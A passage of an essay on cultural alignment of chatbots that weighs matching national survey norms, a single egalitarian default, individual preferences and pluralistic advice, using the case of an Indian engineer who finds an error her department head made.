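A chatbot that matched her country would probably tell her to raise the matter privately and leave the decision to him. There is a good argument for this. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, choose how chatbots talk to people everywhere, and local norms give the people who live with the advice some influence over it. Open contradiction that is harmless in Copenhagen might end a career elsewhere. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that three models' advice was more individualist than people's survey answers by 1.85 points in Nigeria and 0.82 in India. (The gap in Germany was 0.68, so India's isn't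 exceptional.)

But the career argument only justifies advice that takes Indian workplaces into account. The chatbot can warn the engineer that open contradiction is risky without presenting deference as right. Models can also be wrong about the norms they are supposed to match. The same study found that all three models' advice for Japan was more collectivist than Japanese people's survey answers, probably because of old stereotypes.

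GLOBE's "should be" scores weaken the argument further, because managers in every society surveyed wanted less power distance than they reported. A chatbot that matched the "as is" score would reinforce a hierarchy that those managers wanted to reduce. But the "should be" scores may reflect only a wish for change, so they don't establish how much hierarchy Indians would ideally choose.

Matching a national average can also work against dissenters. Suppose 70 of 100 employees would defer to the department head and 30 would object. A chatbot that follows the majority tells all 100 to defer. The 30 are probably more likely to ask the chatbot for advice, since someone who thinks it improper to contradict the head has little reason to ask. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) notes that values within a country vary with age and social position,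 and raises the question of how far models should be allowed to move towards a country's answers.

People of low rank have the most to lose when a model is moved towards a country's answers. GLOBE's scores come from managers like the department head, while much of the harm from deference falls on juniors. The strike example is more complicated, because the preferred reply reflects the answers of a woman who left school early rather than those of a factory owner. Even so, a model trained on many such pairs would also discourage strikes by Brazilian workers who disagree with her.

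Agarwal and colleagues don't filter out answers that many people would find objectionable. If a respondent thinks men have more right to a job than women, their method produces advice that defends this view. They leave others to decide what to do with such data.

### Keeping one egalitarian default

The alternative is to advise the Indian engineer, like a Danish one, to check the figure, tell the department head, and not sign until someone has corrected it. A wrong figure is equally dangerous in both countries, and her nationality is a poor reason to give her less help in standing up to her boss. GLOBE provides some support for this, because no society's "should be" score for power distance reached the midpoint.

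Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) offer a different argument for a single default in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They compared eight models with 66 countries and regions and found that no model could match all of them at once. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1's scores ranged from 0.79 for Egypt to 0.90 for the United States. They propose the average of human opinion as the ideal target. However, such an average needn't be egalitarian. GLOBE's worldwide average for power distance is low in the "should be" answers but high in the "as is" answers.

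The support from GLOBE is also weaker for assertiveness. Managers' wishes differed almost twice as much between societies on assertiveness as on power distance. The scores might therefore justify a common view that juniors should be able to object, but not one about how forcefully they should do so. Managers who want a flatter society may still dislike a junior who refuses to sign. If the engineer loses her job for following the default, the company that chose it doesn't share the loss.

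### Following the individual user

A chatbot could instead ask the engineer what she wants to achieve and what happened to the last person who corrected the department head. This has clear advantages over using a national score. Yao and colleagues found that values differed almost as much between demographic groups within a country as between countries (0.306 against 0.354 on their measure). Participants' own values also differed from those they thought their community expected. One of PLURAL's Japanese evaluators likewise wrote that Japanese society emphasizes harmony but that they personally valued individual expression more.

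The difficulty is finding out what a user values. Yao and colleagues found that users' choices between replies, which are used in preference tuning, are poor evidence of their values. In conversations about values or controversial subjects, users cited agreement with their values in only 11.4% of their explanations for these choices, and helpfulness in 55.7%.

The engineer's wishes also can't settle the matter alone, because the people who will use the building have a stake too. She may prefer to keep quiet, perhaps because she learned to over years in a strict hierarchy, but a chatbot that simply followed her preference would let those people down.

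### Showing several views

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compared 15,000 people in five countries with 21 models and found that people's preferences varied much more than the models' responses. Someone who relies on chatbots may therefore see a narrower range of opinion than exists in her office. A chatbot could describe several options, such as speaking to the department head alone, sending him the calculation as a question, asking a senior colleague to raise it, or refusing to sign. It could also explain how people in her office might see each one.

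This leaves the decision with her, but someone still has to choose which views appear and in what order. It could also make saying nothing about a dangerous roof look like one reasonable opinion among several. In this case, the chatbot should say firmly that someone must correct the figure, and offer different views only on how she could go about it. It would then use its information about India to estimate the risks of each approach, and adjust those estimates based on what she says about her office.

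### Is survey matching too thin?

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, object to measuring culture by survey scores at all. They draw on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who pointed out that a twitch and a wink are the same movement but mean different things. They want models to produce "thick outputs", answers that capture such meanings and respond to the context a user provides. They conclude that a model can be culturally aligned only in a particular exchange, so a general benchmark can't establish cultural alignment.

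For example, if the engineer says "perhaps I have misread the table", she may really be unsure. In some offices, though, everyone would understand that she is telling her department head he is wrong. A power distance score can't separate these meanings, and a rubric might count both as deference.

Defenders of survey matching can reply that its results can at least be checked. Because the targets were explicit, researchers could discover that PLURAL's five versions had become nearly identical, and that Bielik's gains for some Americans came with large losses for Chinese people. Thick answers have no agreed score, and two experts on the same culture might disagree about one. Orlowski and colleagues suggest user feedback and ethnographic study of real conversations, but these checks would be slower and would make models harder to compare.

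Re3Culture suggests that surveys barely predict what people prioritize in real situations. If so, the ease of checking a model against them is a limited advantage. Surveys are therefore better at exposing problems than at showing that advice is good. Researchers could test advice more directly by asking junior and senior Indian engineers, separately, to rate what a chatbot advises about the roof. A few months later, they could ask the juniors who had followed similar advice how it turned out.
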